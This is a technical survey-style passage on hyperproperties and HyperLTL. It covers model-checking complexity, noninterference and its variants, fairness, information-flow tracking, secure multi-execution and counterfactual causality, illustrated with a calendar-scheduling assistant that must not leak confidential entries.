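Finkbeiner's survey collects the known complexity results. The table below shows how the memory or time needed for checking grows with the size of the model when the formula is fixed, and how hard it is to decide whether any system could satisfy a given formula. NL stands for memory that grows with the logarithm of the size, PSPACE for memory that grows polynomially, and EXPSPACE for memory that grows exponentially. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers do.

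| Quantifiers | Checking a model with loops | Checking a model without loops | Could any system comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "for all", or only "there is" | NL | NL | PSPACE |
| "There is", then "for all" | PSPACE | NP | EXPSPACE |
| "For all", then "there is" | PSPACE | coNP | undecidable |
| k alternations, k at least 2 | (k − 1)-fold exponential memory | level k of the polynomial hierarchy | undecidable |

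Coenen and colleagues report that universal formulas are no harder to check than LTL formulas, whether complexity is measured in the size of the model or of the formula. If the model is a tree, logarithmic memory is enough to check any formula. A fixed collection of finite logs forms such a tree, so comparing existing logs takes little memory, but the result applies only to the runs in the collection.

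In 2014, Clarkson and colleagues built a prototype that handled models of up to 10 states in about ten seconds or less. Pacheco tested OmegaHyper and five other tool configurations on 120 published problems, using a laptop and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. OmegaHyper settled 113 of them, including 22 that neither of the two earlier tools of the same kind could settle.

Bounded model checkers search only for counterexamples or witnesses up to a set length. OmegaHyper settled 37 problems that none of them did, and 34 of these needed a proof that no witness exists. The bounded tools settled four that OmegaHyper did not, all with short witnesses in very large models. No tool settled the remaining three, whose combined models have between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ reachable states. Only two of the 120 problems have more than one alternation, so the results give little evidence of how the tools perform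 on formulas with repeated alternation.

All these tools need someone to write a model of the system. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) makes this easier by extending Alloy, a language for describing software designs, so that designers can check hyperproperties without first translating a design into a low-level format.

### Satisfiability and synthesis

The last column of the table covers satisfiability, which means that some set of traces satisfies the formula. Someone who writes several requirements will want to know whether they contradict each other or whether one implies another. One requirement implies another exactly when no system satisfies the first and violates the second.

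Whether one requirement implies another can be decided if both are universal. Violating a universal formula means satisfying an existential one, so asking whether a set of traces can meet the first requirement and violate the second has the form "there is, for all". For a fixed set of hours, a computer could use this method to confirm that an assistant always offering the earliest free hour obeys the scheduling rule.

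Whether some non-empty set of traces satisfies a HyperLTL formula is undecidable when formulas can use "for all" followed by "there is", so no algorithm answers the question correctly for every formula. Each trace may require another trace, which may require yet another, without end. Model checking avoids this problem because the model fixes in advance which traces exist.

Satisfiability is easier to check when the part of the formula after the quantifiers is a safety property. A search will then eventually detect any formula that no system can satisfy, though it may run forever on formulas that some system can satisfy. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (2025) takes advantage of this by translating HyperLTL into first-order logic, for which good provers exist. The paper presents its tool, FOLHyper, as the first that can prove implications beyond the "there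 is, for all" fragment, and reports that it works well on these safety formulas.

Synthesis tries to construct a system that satisfies the formula. It is undecidable in general, even for formulas with only universal quantifiers. Two universal quantifiers, together with the release formula above, are enough to express that each component of a system reacts only to the inputs it can observe. Building several such components that together meet an LTL requirement is the distributed synthesis problem, which is known to be undecidable.

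Synthesis becomes decidable if one either limits the size of the solution or starts from a model of everything the system might do and only removes behaviour. For the assistant, the second approach would mean searching for a filter that makes it comply. The filter in the earlier example, which blocked the hour after a confidential interview, introduced a leak instead.

### What HyperLTL leaves out

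HyperLTL can express only a small part of all hyperproperties. Finkbeiner says that privacy, explainability and fairness are arguably hyperproperties, but that nobody has a unifying language for them. Researchers have extended HyperLTL in several more specific directions.

**A common deadline.** Bounded termination requires a single number of steps within which every run stops. No HyperLTL formula can express a deadline shared by all traces. A logic called FO[<, E] can, because it quantifies over moments instead of traces and has a predicate E(x, y), which means that x and y are the same number of steps into their traces. If "stopped" stays true once a run has stopped, bounded termination becomes

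∃x ∀y. E(x, y) → stopped(y).

HyperQPTL, which adds quantifiers over propositions to HyperLTL, can express everything that FO[<, E] can. Its model-checking problem is still decidable.

An observer knows a fact at some moment if the fact holds on every trace that has looked the same to the observer so far. For example, a colleague might know from an offer of 11 that the 9 o'clock entry is confidential. Sources disagree about how much of this HyperLTL can express. Clarkson and colleagues state a theorem that HyperLTL subsumes epistemic temporal logic, which is LTL with an operator for knowledge. Finkbeiner reports a later result that each logic can express things the other cannot.

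The likely explanation is that the logic has changed. The 2014 paper allows formulas to include extra propositions that the system leaves free, and uses them to show that HyperLTL contains QPTL. This amounts to quantifying over propositions, which is now done in HyperQPTL, a logic that does contain epistemic temporal logic. *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2014) instead starts from HyperCTL*, in which quantifiers may also appear after temporal operators, and lets the quantifiers range over paths that have already diverged from the current one.

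Second-order HyperLTL quantifies over sets of traces as well as single traces. Its model-checking problem is undecidable in general. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (2026) shows that, for a fragment based on fixpoints, checking a tree-shaped model takes polynomial time and checking a model without loops takes exponential time.

HyperLTL can require that an outcome be possible, but not that it be equally likely in two situations. Logics such as PHL and HyperPCTL add probabilities.

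HyperLTL compares traces step by step, matching step 5 of one with step 5 of another, even when the traces run at different speeds. Suppose the assistant takes one extra step to read a calendar with a confidential entry, then offers 10, as it would have anyway. The release formula is false because at step 1 one trace contains an offer and the other does not. This verdict is right if colleagues can notice the delay, but otherwise it is a false alarm.

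Asynchronous HyperLTL deals with this by adding trajectories, which specify which traces move forward at each moment. A formula can then require that any two runs have some trajectory along which their offers agree. In the example, such a trajectory holds the faster run at its first state for one extra step. Other logics ignore repeated states (stuttering) or let time pass only on selected traces (contexts).

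Model checking is decidable for HyperLTL, but these additions make it undecidable. *The Complexity of Generalized HyperLTL with Stuttering and Contexts* (2025) proves that adding either stuttering or contexts makes the problem as hard as deciding truth in second-order arithmetic, the theory of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Regaud and Zimmermann (2026) prove the same for trajectories in *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL*.

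For these logics, model checking is harder than satisfiability, whereas in HyperLTL satisfiability is harder. Every satisfiable formula is satisfied by some countable set of traces, which can be built by starting with one trace and repeatedly adding the traces that the quantifiers require. But a model checker has to account for every trace of the model it is given, and a finite model with loops can have uncountably many. Regaud and Zimmermann also list "simple" fragments of the stuttering logics for which model checking is decidable and has about the same complexity as for HyperLTL.

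## Noninterference, determinism and equal treatment

The scheduling rule is one of a family of requirements that some piece of information must not affect what a certain person sees. The first was noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for a computer that several people share. Later ones differ in how they treat systems that can respond to the same input in more than one way, and in how much they let the information affect what the person sees. Some notions of fairness have the same form.

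### Deleting the protected user's commands

Goguen and Meseguer model the computer as a deterministic machine. Users give commands, each command may change the machine's state, and the state determines what each user sees. Let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Write see_u(w) for what user u sees after the machine has carried out w, and purge_G(w) for what remains of w after deleting every command from the group G. Then

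G does not interfere with u exactly when see_u(w) = see_u(purge_G(w)) for every sequence w.

Suppose a scheduling assistant's calendar already has an entry at 9 o'clock. A manager marks the entry as confidential, a colleague asks for a time, and the assistant offers 11. If the manager's command is removed and the colleague makes the same request, the assistant offers 10. The manager therefore interferes with the colleague. Showing this takes two executions, one with the command and one without.

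The definition also applies to particular commands, not just users. Goguen and Meseguer consider the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If these commands do not interfere with a user, and F did not exist at the start, then the machine will always report to that user that F does not exist, whatever other users have done with it.

Earlier work mostly described security as access control, a list of who may read or write what. Rushby writes in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) that it is easy to build systems that follow such a list exactly and are still obviously insecure. The scheduling assistant, which is allowed to read the calendar, is a mild example.

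HyperLTL compares traces step by step, so deleting a command is awkward because everything after it moves up. Coenen and colleagues vary the secret instead. Write h for a secret input, l for a public input and o for a public output, each a single bit to keep the formulas short. Noninterference becomes

∀π ∀π′. G (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′).

If the public inputs of two executions always agree, so do their public outputs. This follows from the version of noninterference that purges G's commands. Two command sequences that differ only in those commands are identical after the purge, so u must see the same thing after both.

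Swapping the roles of high-level and low-level users gives requirements that have nothing to do with secrets. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, gives the example of a system that serves both. Integrity may require that low-level input not affect what high-level users see, and availability may require that low-level behaviour never delay them.

### Observational determinism

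A program with several threads is not deterministic, because a scheduler decides which thread runs next. Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, require such a program to look deterministic to anyone who sees only its public part. Finkbeiner writes this as

∀π ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′).

This formula compares public inputs only at the first step, so it suits programs that read all their input at the start. The scheduling rule R is observational determinism with the request and the free hours as public inputs.

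To see why anyone would want such a strict rule, take a program with three threads, each of which makes one assignment:

out := true | out := false | out := secret

As with the earlier system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, the possible results are the same whatever the secret is. But "out" keeps the last value assigned to it, so if the scheduler tends to run the third thread last, "out" usually equals the secret. Zdancewic and Myers point out that even the first two threads alone could leak information about the secret. The code for one assignment might share a line of the processor's cache with data that another program uses only when the secret has a certain value, and this could affect which assignment runs last.

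Observational determinism excludes both programs. It still lets threads run in any order as long as the order doesn't affect what an observer can see. Zdancewic and Myers ensure this by forbidding races, so if two threads access the same memory location and at least one writes, the program must fix the order of the accesses.

Whether a program satisfies observational determinism depends on what counts as public output. Clarkson and colleagues describe a loop that subtracts 1 from a secret number until it reaches zero. The loop never writes anything public, so it satisfies observational determinism, but anyone with a clock can estimate the number from the running time. Zdancewic and Myers leave timing by external clocks to other methods, such as padding the total running time. They do not allow a delay in one thread to change the order of public writes, since a program can use that to copy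 a secret reliably. They ignore whether a program stops, arguing that this reveals one bit on average.

### Noninference and generalized noninterference

Observational determinism forbids harmless coin tosses. Two weaker requirements allow them.

**Noninference.** For every run there is one without secret input in which the public observer sees the same. If h = 0 stands for "no secret input", the formula is

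∀π ∃π′. G (¬h_π′ ∧ (l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′)).

**Generalized noninterference (GNI).** Every secret input that occurs in some run must be compatible with everything the public observer might see:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. G ((h_π ↔ h_π″) ∧ (l_π′ ↔ l_π″) ∧ (o_π′ ↔ o_π″)).

The run π″ combines the secret input of π with the public input and output of π′.

Five small systems are enough to distinguish the requirements. Each takes one secret bit h, has no public input, and outputs one bit o. The table lists each system's possible runs as pairs (h, o).

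| System | Runs | Observational determinism | GNI | Noninference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | yes | yes | yes |
| Tosses a coin | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | no | yes | yes |
| Tosses a coin if h = 0, outputs 1 if h = 1 | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | no | no | yes |
| Outputs h | (0,0), (1,1) | no | no | no |
| Always receives h = 1 and outputs 0 | (1,0) | yes | yes | no |

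The third system shows why McLean considers noninference too weak. Adding a secret input changes what the observer may see, and an observer who sees a 0 knows that h is 0. The requirement still holds because the only run with h = 1 outputs 1, and one of the runs with h = 0 also outputs 1. McLean also considers noninference too strong for systems that produce secret output without secret input, because his definition deletes secret outputs as well as secret inputs. The formula above doesn't restrict secret outputs, and corresponds to his generalized noninference.

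The fifth system reveals nothing. It breaks noninference only because it never runs without a secret input.

*MGHyper* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and Hans, 2018) presents a tool that searches for a set of traces that satisfies one formula but violates another, trying single-trace sets first and then larger ones. The researchers used it to show that GNI does not imply noninference, and that none of three versions of observational determinism implies either property. Each check took less than 0.05 seconds.

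These results depend on systems that do not accept every combination of inputs. Suppose the public input l always equals the secret h, and the system's output o is l. Runs with the same l have the same o, so observational determinism holds. GNI fails because it requires a run with h = 0 and l = 1, which does not exist. Someone who knows l can work out h without seeing the output, so the leak does not come from the system.

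McLean says that security researchers usually assume that a system accepts all inputs. Under this assumption, observational determinism implies GNI, which implies noninference:

1. Take any runs t₁ and t₂. Some run t₃ has the secret inputs of t₁ and the public inputs of t₂. By observational determinism, its public outputs equal those of t₂, so t₃ is the run that GNI requires.
2. Take any run t. Some run has no secret input. GNI supplies a run that combines this absence with everything public in t, as noninference requires.

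None of the three is a trace property, but they fail the closure test in different ways.

- Observational determinism is not closed under unions. The systems {(0,0)} and {(1,1)} each satisfy it, and together they form the system that outputs h. It is closed under subsets.
- Noninference is not closed under subsets. The system that always outputs 0 satisfies it, but without the run (0,0) only (1,0) remains, which has no partner. It is closed under unions, because each run keeps its partner when systems merge.
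- GNI fails both conditions. The two one-run systems above also show that it is not closed under unions, and removing (1,0) from the coin tosser turns it into the third system.

An auditor can prove a breach of observational determinism with two logs, but no finite number of logs can prove a breach of GNI or noninference, because the missing run may be one that nobody has recorded. Clarkson and Schneider show that the same limit applies to a large class of requirements about which runs are possible, because all of them are hyperliveness. Anyone who wants to check compliance from logs therefore has a reason to choose observational determinism, even where a random choice would do no harm. It also takes less computation to check on a model, since its formula has no quantifier alternation.

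McLean proves that if two systems both satisfy GNI and the output of one feeds into the other, the combined system also satisfies GNI. The same holds for noninference. If the second system also feeds its output back into the first, the combined system still satisfies noninference but may not satisfy GNI.

### The permitted view

Plain noninterference is too strict for most useful tasks. An assistant whose offers did not depend on the calendar at all would propose hours that are already taken. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a password checker, which has to reveal whether the entered password is correct. They allow this and nothing more:

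∀π ∀π′. ((l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ X (correct_π ↔ correct_π′)) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′).

Here l stands for the public input at the first step, and "correct" is true at the next step if the entered password is right. Suppose someone enters "apple" in two runs, and the stored password is "angle" in one and "melon" in the other. The entry is wrong in both runs, so the checker must give the same response both times. If it adds a hint when the first letter is right, it breaks the rule.

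The general form uses a function v that extracts the permitted view from the protected information:

For any traces t and t′ in T, if in(t) = in(t′) and v(secret(t)) = v(secret(t′)), then out(t) = out(t′).

For the scheduling assistant, secret(t) is the calendar, and v reduces it to a list of free hours. Rule R gets the same result by including the free hours in the permitted inputs.

The rule is plain observational determinism if v discards the whole secret, but if v keeps the whole secret, the assistant may reveal anything as long as it doesn't act at random. A view that seems to reveal little can also reveal a lot over time. Each wrong guess at a password rules out one possibility, so someone with enough guesses will find the password even though the checker obeys the formula. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave aside this kind of problem, where someone infers forbidden information from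 permitted information.

Rushby studies policies that restrict the route information takes rather than its content. In his main example, a controller encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The body of each message passes through an encryption device, while the header goes through a bypass because the network's switches have to read it. Under the policy, information may travel from the input side to the output side only through the encryption device or the bypass.

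Information may flow from the input to the encryption device and from there to the output, but not directly from input to output. Plain noninterference cannot express this policy because the input side does interfere with the output side. A command from the input side may affect the output side only if the encryption device or the bypass has acted in between, so applying the policy to a command requires looking at what happened after it. Rushby notes that what these components may do is a separate question. A bypass that forwarded whole messages unencrypted would obey the policy, so the bypass needs a permitted view of its own.

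### Fair schedulers and fair decisions

In computer science, "fairness" usually refers to schedulers, and means roughly that whoever keeps asking is eventually served. There are two standard versions:

- Weak fairness: F G ask → G F served
- Strong fairness: G F ask → G F served

Weak fairness guarantees service to a process that, from some point on, requests it at every step. Strong fairness also guarantees service to a process that keeps requesting it with gaps in between. For example, if a process makes requests only at odd steps and the scheduler checks for them only at even steps, the process is never served. This violates strong fairness but not weak fairness. Both are liveness properties, so no finite log can show a violation.

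Fairness towards people usually involves a comparison. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require a decision procedure to treat similar people similarly. Let M(x) be the probabilities with which it gives person x each possible decision. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are in respects that matter for the decision, and let D measure how different two sets of probabilities are. Individual fairness is then

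D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all people x and y.

For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between the two probabilities of "yes".

If the procedure is deterministic and "similar" means "equally qualified", this becomes

∀π ∀π′. (qualifications agree) → G (decisions agree),

which is observational determinism again, with qualifications as the public input. A trait such as ethnic origin takes the place of the secret. Two files can prove a breach: two equally qualified applicants, one accepted and one not.

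Deterministic rules are much harder to write when they must treat similar applicants the same. Suppose a bank considers two credit scores similar if they are within five points, and gives similar applicants the same decision. Then 600 and 605 get the same decision, as do 605 and 610, and so on up to 800, so the bank must accept everybody or nobody. The bank has more options if it uses probabilities and requires only that two applicants' chances of approval differ by at most d, their difference in score divided by 100. For example, the probability of approval could rise evenly from 0 at 650 to 1 at 750. Applicants one point apart would then differ by at most 0.01 in their chance of approval, which d allows. A fixed cutoff at 700 fails because the chance of approval jumps from 0 at 699 to 1 at 700. Checking such a rule takes many decisions, since one refusal is little evidence of the probability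 of refusal. Someone also has to choose d, and people who disagree about which differences matter will disagree about whether the bank is fair.

Group parity concerns rates instead. It requires that two groups receive favourable decisions about equally often:

|Pr(yes | group 1) − Pr(yes | group 2)| ≤ ε.

Neither requirement implies the other. Suppose two groups of four applicants each contain two qualified people, and an employer hires the two qualified people from the first group and the two unqualified people from the second. The hiring rates are equal, but equally qualified people get different decisions. If instead the first group has three qualified people and the second has one, and the employer hires exactly those four, equally qualified people get the same decision, but the hiring rates are 75% and 25%.

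Like the mean response time, group parity depends on all the decisions together. A hundred lopsided decisions may be strong statistical evidence against parity, but they do not refute it with certainty if other decisions could balance them. Counterfactual fairness, discussed in the next section, depends on what would have happened to the same person with a different trait.

### Robustness

An engineer calls a system robust if a small disturbance cannot push it far off course. Finkbeiner mentions uses of the idea that range from embedded controllers to sorting algorithms. Like individual fairness, robustness limits how much outputs may differ when inputs are close. Coenen and colleagues express one version, called robust cleanness, with two fixed thresholds, κᵢ for inputs and κₒ for outputs. If φ W ψ means that φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does, then for a deterministic system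 the requirement amounts to

∀π ∀π′. (outputs differ by at most κₒ) W (inputs differ by more than κᵢ).

For systems that can respond in several ways, the formula adds an existential quantifier. For any two runs π and π′, there must be a run with the inputs of π′ that stays close to π.

One purpose of comparing executions is to find software that works against the people who rely on it. For example, an engine controller might clean the exhaust only when the car follows the speed profile of the official emissions test. A slightly different profile would then produce far more pollution. Comparing two drives would show this jump, but the log of either drive alone would show only low or high emissions.

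### What a tracker misses on a single run

One way to enforce noninterference is to attach labels to data and follow them as the program runs. The tracker labels the secret, passes the label on to every value the program computes from it, and blocks any public output that carries the label. This catches out := secret, which is an explicit flow. Now consider

out := 0; if secret then out := 1

If the secret is false, the only assignment that runs is out := 0. The tracker allows this output because no secret data was copied into it. But an observer who knows the program learns from the 0 that the secret is false, because the other assignment did not run. This is an implicit flow, and the tracker misses it because an untaken branch leaves no trace in the data. The tracker also misses the case in which the secret is true, since the number 1 in the program's text is not secret.

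The leak remains even if the tracker labels as secret everything the program assigns when it runs a branch that depends on a secret. When the secret is true, the tracker blocks the output. When the secret is false, the branch does not run, "out" keeps its public label, and the 0 goes through as before. The observer can therefore learn the secret from whether a 0 appears.

The repair would work for an example from Clarkson and colleagues that sets "out" to 1 if a secret number is zero and to 0 otherwise. Both branches assign to "out", so it gets the label either way.

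The repair can even create a leak. The program

out := 0; if secret then out := 0

always outputs 0 and is harmless. With the repaired tracker, the 0 appears only when the secret is false.

### Conservative tracking

A tracker can avoid this by reading the program's text as well as following the run. At each branch that depends on a secret, it labels every variable that either side could change, including the side that doesn't run. It then blocks both programs for both values of the secret, and the observer learns nothing from the output.

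The tracker blocks the leaking program, but it also blocks the harmless one. The single-trace argument made some false alarms likely, since the tracker checks each run without comparing it to any other. If the scheduling assistant reads whole calendar entries, and the tracker labels everything computed from an entry as secret, the tracker will block every offer, including those of an assistant that always picks the earliest free hour.

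### Type systems and proofs

A type system applies similar rules before the program runs. The programmer marks variables as secret or public, and the compiler rejects any assignment of secret data to a public variable and any assignment to a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. These checks don't slow the program down at run time, and a program that passes is safe on every run. But the compiler rejects the harmless program too, so the programmer has to rewrite it.

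A checker that analyses programs in more detail can reject fewer secure ones. For example, the program out := secret; out := 0 is secure if the observer sees "out" only at the end. A checker that ignores the order of statements rejects it, while one that accounts for order can determine that the second assignment erases the secret. In *A New Algorithm for Low-Deterministic Security*, Giffhorn and Snelting check a form of observational determinism for concurrent programs by analysing which statements can influence which others, and find that accounting for order is the key to precision.

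Threads make noninterference harder to enforce. Zdancewic and Myers argue that most earlier type systems for concurrent programs are too restrictive to be practical, largely because they try to rule out every leak through timing. Their own language uses a type system to control flows through data and branches, and a separate check for races to prevent leaks through the order of writes.

A proof by hand can accept programs that a type system rejects. Rushby presents a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which replaces the comparison of whole runs with conditions on single steps. One first decides, for each observer, which states of the machine "look the same". The machine satisfies noninterference if three conditions hold:

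1. In states that look the same to an observer, the observer gets the same outputs.
2. Carrying out the same command in two states that look the same leads to states that again look the same.
3. A command from someone who must not interfere with the observer leads to a state that looks the same as the one before.

Two copies of the machine start in the same state. The first runs the full sequence of commands, and the second runs the purged sequence. When both copies carry out a command, condition 2 keeps their states looking the same. When only the first copy carries out a command, condition 3 ensures this. By condition 1, the observer never sees a difference.

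For the scheduling assistant, let two states look the same to the colleague if they have the same free hours and the same pending request. Marking an entry as confidential changes neither, so condition 3 holds for that command. An assistant that offers the earliest free hour also meets condition 1. The assistant that leaves a gap after confidential entries breaks condition 1 because it makes different offers in states that look the same. If we defined those states as looking different, marking an entry as confidential would break condition 3 instead.

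The proof requires human work to find a suitable notion of "looks the same" and to describe the program precisely enough.

### Secure multi-execution

Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference through Secure Multi-Execution*, avoid analysing the program at all. They run it once for each level of secrecy. With two levels, there are two copies:

- The public copy receives the public inputs and a fixed dummy value in place of each secret. Only this copy may produce public output.
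- The secret copy receives the real inputs, and only its secret output counts.

The copy that produces the public output never receives the secret, so the output cannot depend on the secret. If this copy also runs first, the secret cannot affect when the output appears.

Suppose the dummy value is "false". The table shows what an observer sees with each method when running the two example programs.

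| Method | Leaking program: if secret then out := 1 | Harmless program: if secret then out := 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Following data only | 1 if the secret is true, otherwise 0 | always 0 |
| Also labelling assignments in the branch that runs | nothing if the secret is true, otherwise 0 | nothing if the secret is true, otherwise 0 |
| Conservative tracking | nothing | nothing |
| Type system | the program never runs | the program never runs |
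| Secure multi-execution | always 0 | always 0 |

Only secure multi-execution stops the leak without affecting the harmless program. In general, it gives each observer of a compliant program the same outputs as before, although the order of outputs to different observers may change.

Running a separate copy of the program for each level roughly doubles computing time and memory when there are two levels. If there are k separate secrets and each observer may know a different selection of them, there can be as many as 2^k levels, so ten secrets could require 1,024 copies. Programs that act on the world also need careful handling because, for example, two copies must not both book the same room.

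Another drawback is that it silently changes the behaviour of a non-compliant program. When the secret is true, the observer gets 0 instead of the 1 that the leaking program would have output. If the program was supposed to output that 1, it no longer does its job. Comparing the copies can detect some of these cases, because a deterministic program violates noninterference if its secret copy would have produced different public output. When the secret is false, however, both copies receive the same value, so the comparison doesn't reveal the leak.

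Secure multi-execution can also be used with a permitted view. For the scheduling assistant, the copy that writes to colleagues would receive a calendar in which every entry is marked only "busy". That copy then gets the same input in runs A and B, so if it is deterministic, it offers the same hour in both. A second copy with the full calendar could still send the user a private summary of the day.

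## "Would have acted the same otherwise"

The user of the scheduling assistant wants it to make the offer it would have made if the other slot had been busy for a different reason. As worded, this rule concerns one run and what would have happened in its place. Finkbeiner describes noninterference in similar terms, writing that an observer sees what "would result without A's actions", where A is the protected user. The formulas in the previous sections instead compare runs that the system can actually produce, which is one of three ways to make "would have acted the same otherwise" precise.

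### Three readings

**All pairs.** Any two runs with the same permitted inputs contain the same offer. This is rule R, a form of observational determinism.

**Intervention.** Start from the run that happened and change the reason, but keep everything that does not depend on it, including the outcome of any random choice. Then work out the new offer. This reading comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose causal models Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, summarize. A model has background variables, which nothing in the model explains, and observable variables, each with an equation that computes it from other variables. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value. For the assistant, a single equation matters:

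offer = f(free hours, reason, coin).

The assistant would have acted the same if f still gives the same hour after a change to the reason alone.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true" holds when ψ is true in the worlds most similar to ours in which φ is true. If we treat runs as worlds, we have to choose what counts as similar, then find the run most similar to the actual one among those where the reason is different, and compare the offers in the two runs.

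All three agree if the assistant is deterministic, its inputs can occur in any combination, and only changes to inputs count against similarity:

1. Changing the reason by intervention gives the offer f(free hours, new reason).
2. Since every combination of inputs occurs in some run, there is a run with exactly these inputs. No run with the new reason is closer to the actual one, because nothing else about the inputs has changed. Its offer is also f(free hours, new reason), so the intervention and nearest-run readings give the same answer.
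3. If that answer is "the same offer" for every run and every new reason, then any two runs with the same free hours contain the same offer, as the all-pairs reading requires. Conversely, if all such pairs agree, no change of reason alters an offer.

Step 3 must include the words "every run" because an assistant that would have acted the same otherwise on one day can still break R on other days. For example, the assistant that leaves an hour's gap after a confidential entry breaks R, but on a day when both 9 and 10 o'clock are taken, it offers 11 whatever the reason for the 9 o'clock entry.

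### Two assistants with a coin

The readings give different results once the assistant makes random choices. Suppose 10 and 11 o'clock are free and two assistants break the tie by tossing a coin. The plain assistant offers 10 on heads and 11 on tails. The reversing assistant does the same when the 9 o'clock entry is ordinary, but offers 11 on heads and 10 on tails when the entry is confidential. The table shows whether each assistant would have acted the same if the reason had been different.

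| Assistant | All pairs | Intervention | Nearest run, ignoring the coin | Nearest run, matching the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always offers 10 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plain coin | no | yes | no | yes |
| Reversing coin | no | no | no | no |

The plain assistant never looks at the reason, but it fails the all-pairs reading because it chooses by coin toss, which R excludes. If similarity ignores the coin, runs with heads and runs with tails are equally close to the actual run. It is then false that the assistant would have offered the same hour, though it might have.

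The reversing assistant uses the reason in every run, but a colleague who can't see the coin learns nothing about the reason from its offers, since it offers each hour half the time in either case. So the intervention reading suits a user who does not want the reason to influence the choice. A user who only wants to keep the reason secret can accept both assistants.

If the traces record the calendar and the offer but not the coin, the two assistants have the same set of traces, with the same probabilities. A hyperproperty must accept both or neither, since it depends only on the set of traces. The intervention reading accepts one and rejects the other, so it is not a hyperproperty of these traces. It becomes a hyperproperty if the traces also record the coin, because we can then require that any two runs with the same free hours and the same toss contain the same offer.

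### Why a pile of logs is not enough

Even an auditor with thousands of the assistant's logs often can't find the alternative run among them, because it never happened. In a forty-slot week, the free hours alone can form 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, patterns. If no two logs share the same request and the same free hours, the logs satisfy R automatically, whatever the assistant does with confidential entries.

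Comparing logs that don't match is worse, because inputs are often correlated. Suppose a company holds confidential interviews with candidates on Fridays, when other meetings also fill up the mornings. An assistant that ignores the reasons for calendar entries will still offer later hours on days with confidential ones, so it will look indiscreet in a chart of its logs.

Correlated inputs also make the three readings differ for deterministic assistants. Suppose the only confidential entries are interviews at 9, and they occur only on days when 10 is also taken. The assistant that leaves a gap then satisfies the all-pairs reading, since no two possible runs have the same free hours and different offers, and it reveals nothing in this company. But if we intervene on an ordinary day when it offers 10, and change the 9 o'clock entry to an interview, it offers 11 instead. Its offers still depend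 on the confidential entry, and will leak information if the company changes its timetable so that interviews also fall on days when 10 is free.

The nearest-run reading has the opposite problem if it considers only runs that the company's timetable allows. On any possible day with an interview, 10 o'clock is taken, so even an assistant that always picks the earliest free hour would have offered 11 instead of 10. The calendar causes this difference, and one can avoid blaming the assistant for it only by including runs that never occur in practice.

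The direct way to get the missing run is to run the assistant again with one input changed and everything else the same. This requires access to the assistant and control over its inputs, which old logs don't provide.

### Causes in temporal logic

Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (2022), combine causal reasoning with the theory of traces to ask whether some behaviour of a run's inputs caused some behaviour of its outputs. One of their examples is an arbiter, a component that gives two clients turns at a shared resource. A badly designed arbiter may alternate between them without waiting for requests. If each client happens to ask at the right moments, the log looks like a list of requests and answers. Removing one client's requests while keeping the other's shows that the arbiter would have issued the same grants anyway.

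Their definition adapts one by Halpern and Pearl. A property C of the inputs is a cause of a property E of the outputs on a run t if three conditions hold:

1. C and E both hold on t.
2. For every nearest input sequence on which C fails, the system can avoid E, possibly with the help of a contingency.
3. No narrower property than C meets conditions 1 and 2.

A contingency resets part of the alternative run to what actually happened. Suppose a client requests the resource at the first and second steps and receives one grant, at the second step. Without the first request, the second would have led to a grant at the third step. The first request therefore seems to make no difference to whether a grant occurs if we simply compare the two runs. But the second request led to no grant in the actual run, so the contingency holds the third step of the alternative run at "no grant". The alternative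 run then has no grant, and the first request counts as the cause.

Coenen and colleagues also prove that causation of this kind is not a trace property, as others had conjectured. Their proof uses two systems, which one can picture as machines with a light. On one machine, the light comes on at the second step unless somebody presses a button at the first. The other machine has no button, and its light always comes on at the second step. Both machines can produce the run in which nobody presses anything and the light comes on. Not pressing the button caused the light to come on in the first machine, but not in the second, where it would have come on regardless.

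Suppose there were a trace property P that a machine satisfies exactly when not pressing the button caused the light to come on in this run. The machine with the button would satisfy P, so all its runs would lie in P. The other machine's only run is one of these, so that machine would satisfy P too. This is a contradiction, because removing the other runs also removed the cause. The log of this run therefore can't show whether not pressing the button mattered.

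A proposed cause can be checked with a model of the system. Coenen and colleagues extend the model to include the runs with contingencies, and express the three conditions as a formula in HyperQPTL, which adds quantifiers over propositions to HyperLTL. A model checker can then decide whether the cause is correct for any run that eventually repeats a loop forever. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds causes instead of only checking proposed ones.

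*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) uses Lewis's theory directly. Its logic adds "would" and "might" to temporal formulas and treats infinite traces as worlds. This raises two difficulties, which the paper illustrates with an elevator in a three-storey building that goes up one floor, then down one floor, forever.

- There may be no nearest run. Consider "If the elevator had eventually only moved down, it would eventually have stayed on the bottom floor." A run in which it gives up moving upwards after a hundred steps is closer to the actual run than one in which it does so after ten, and a thousand steps is closer still. Lewis's definition allows for this. A "would" statement is true if, from some such run onwards, every closer run of that kind also meets the conclusion.
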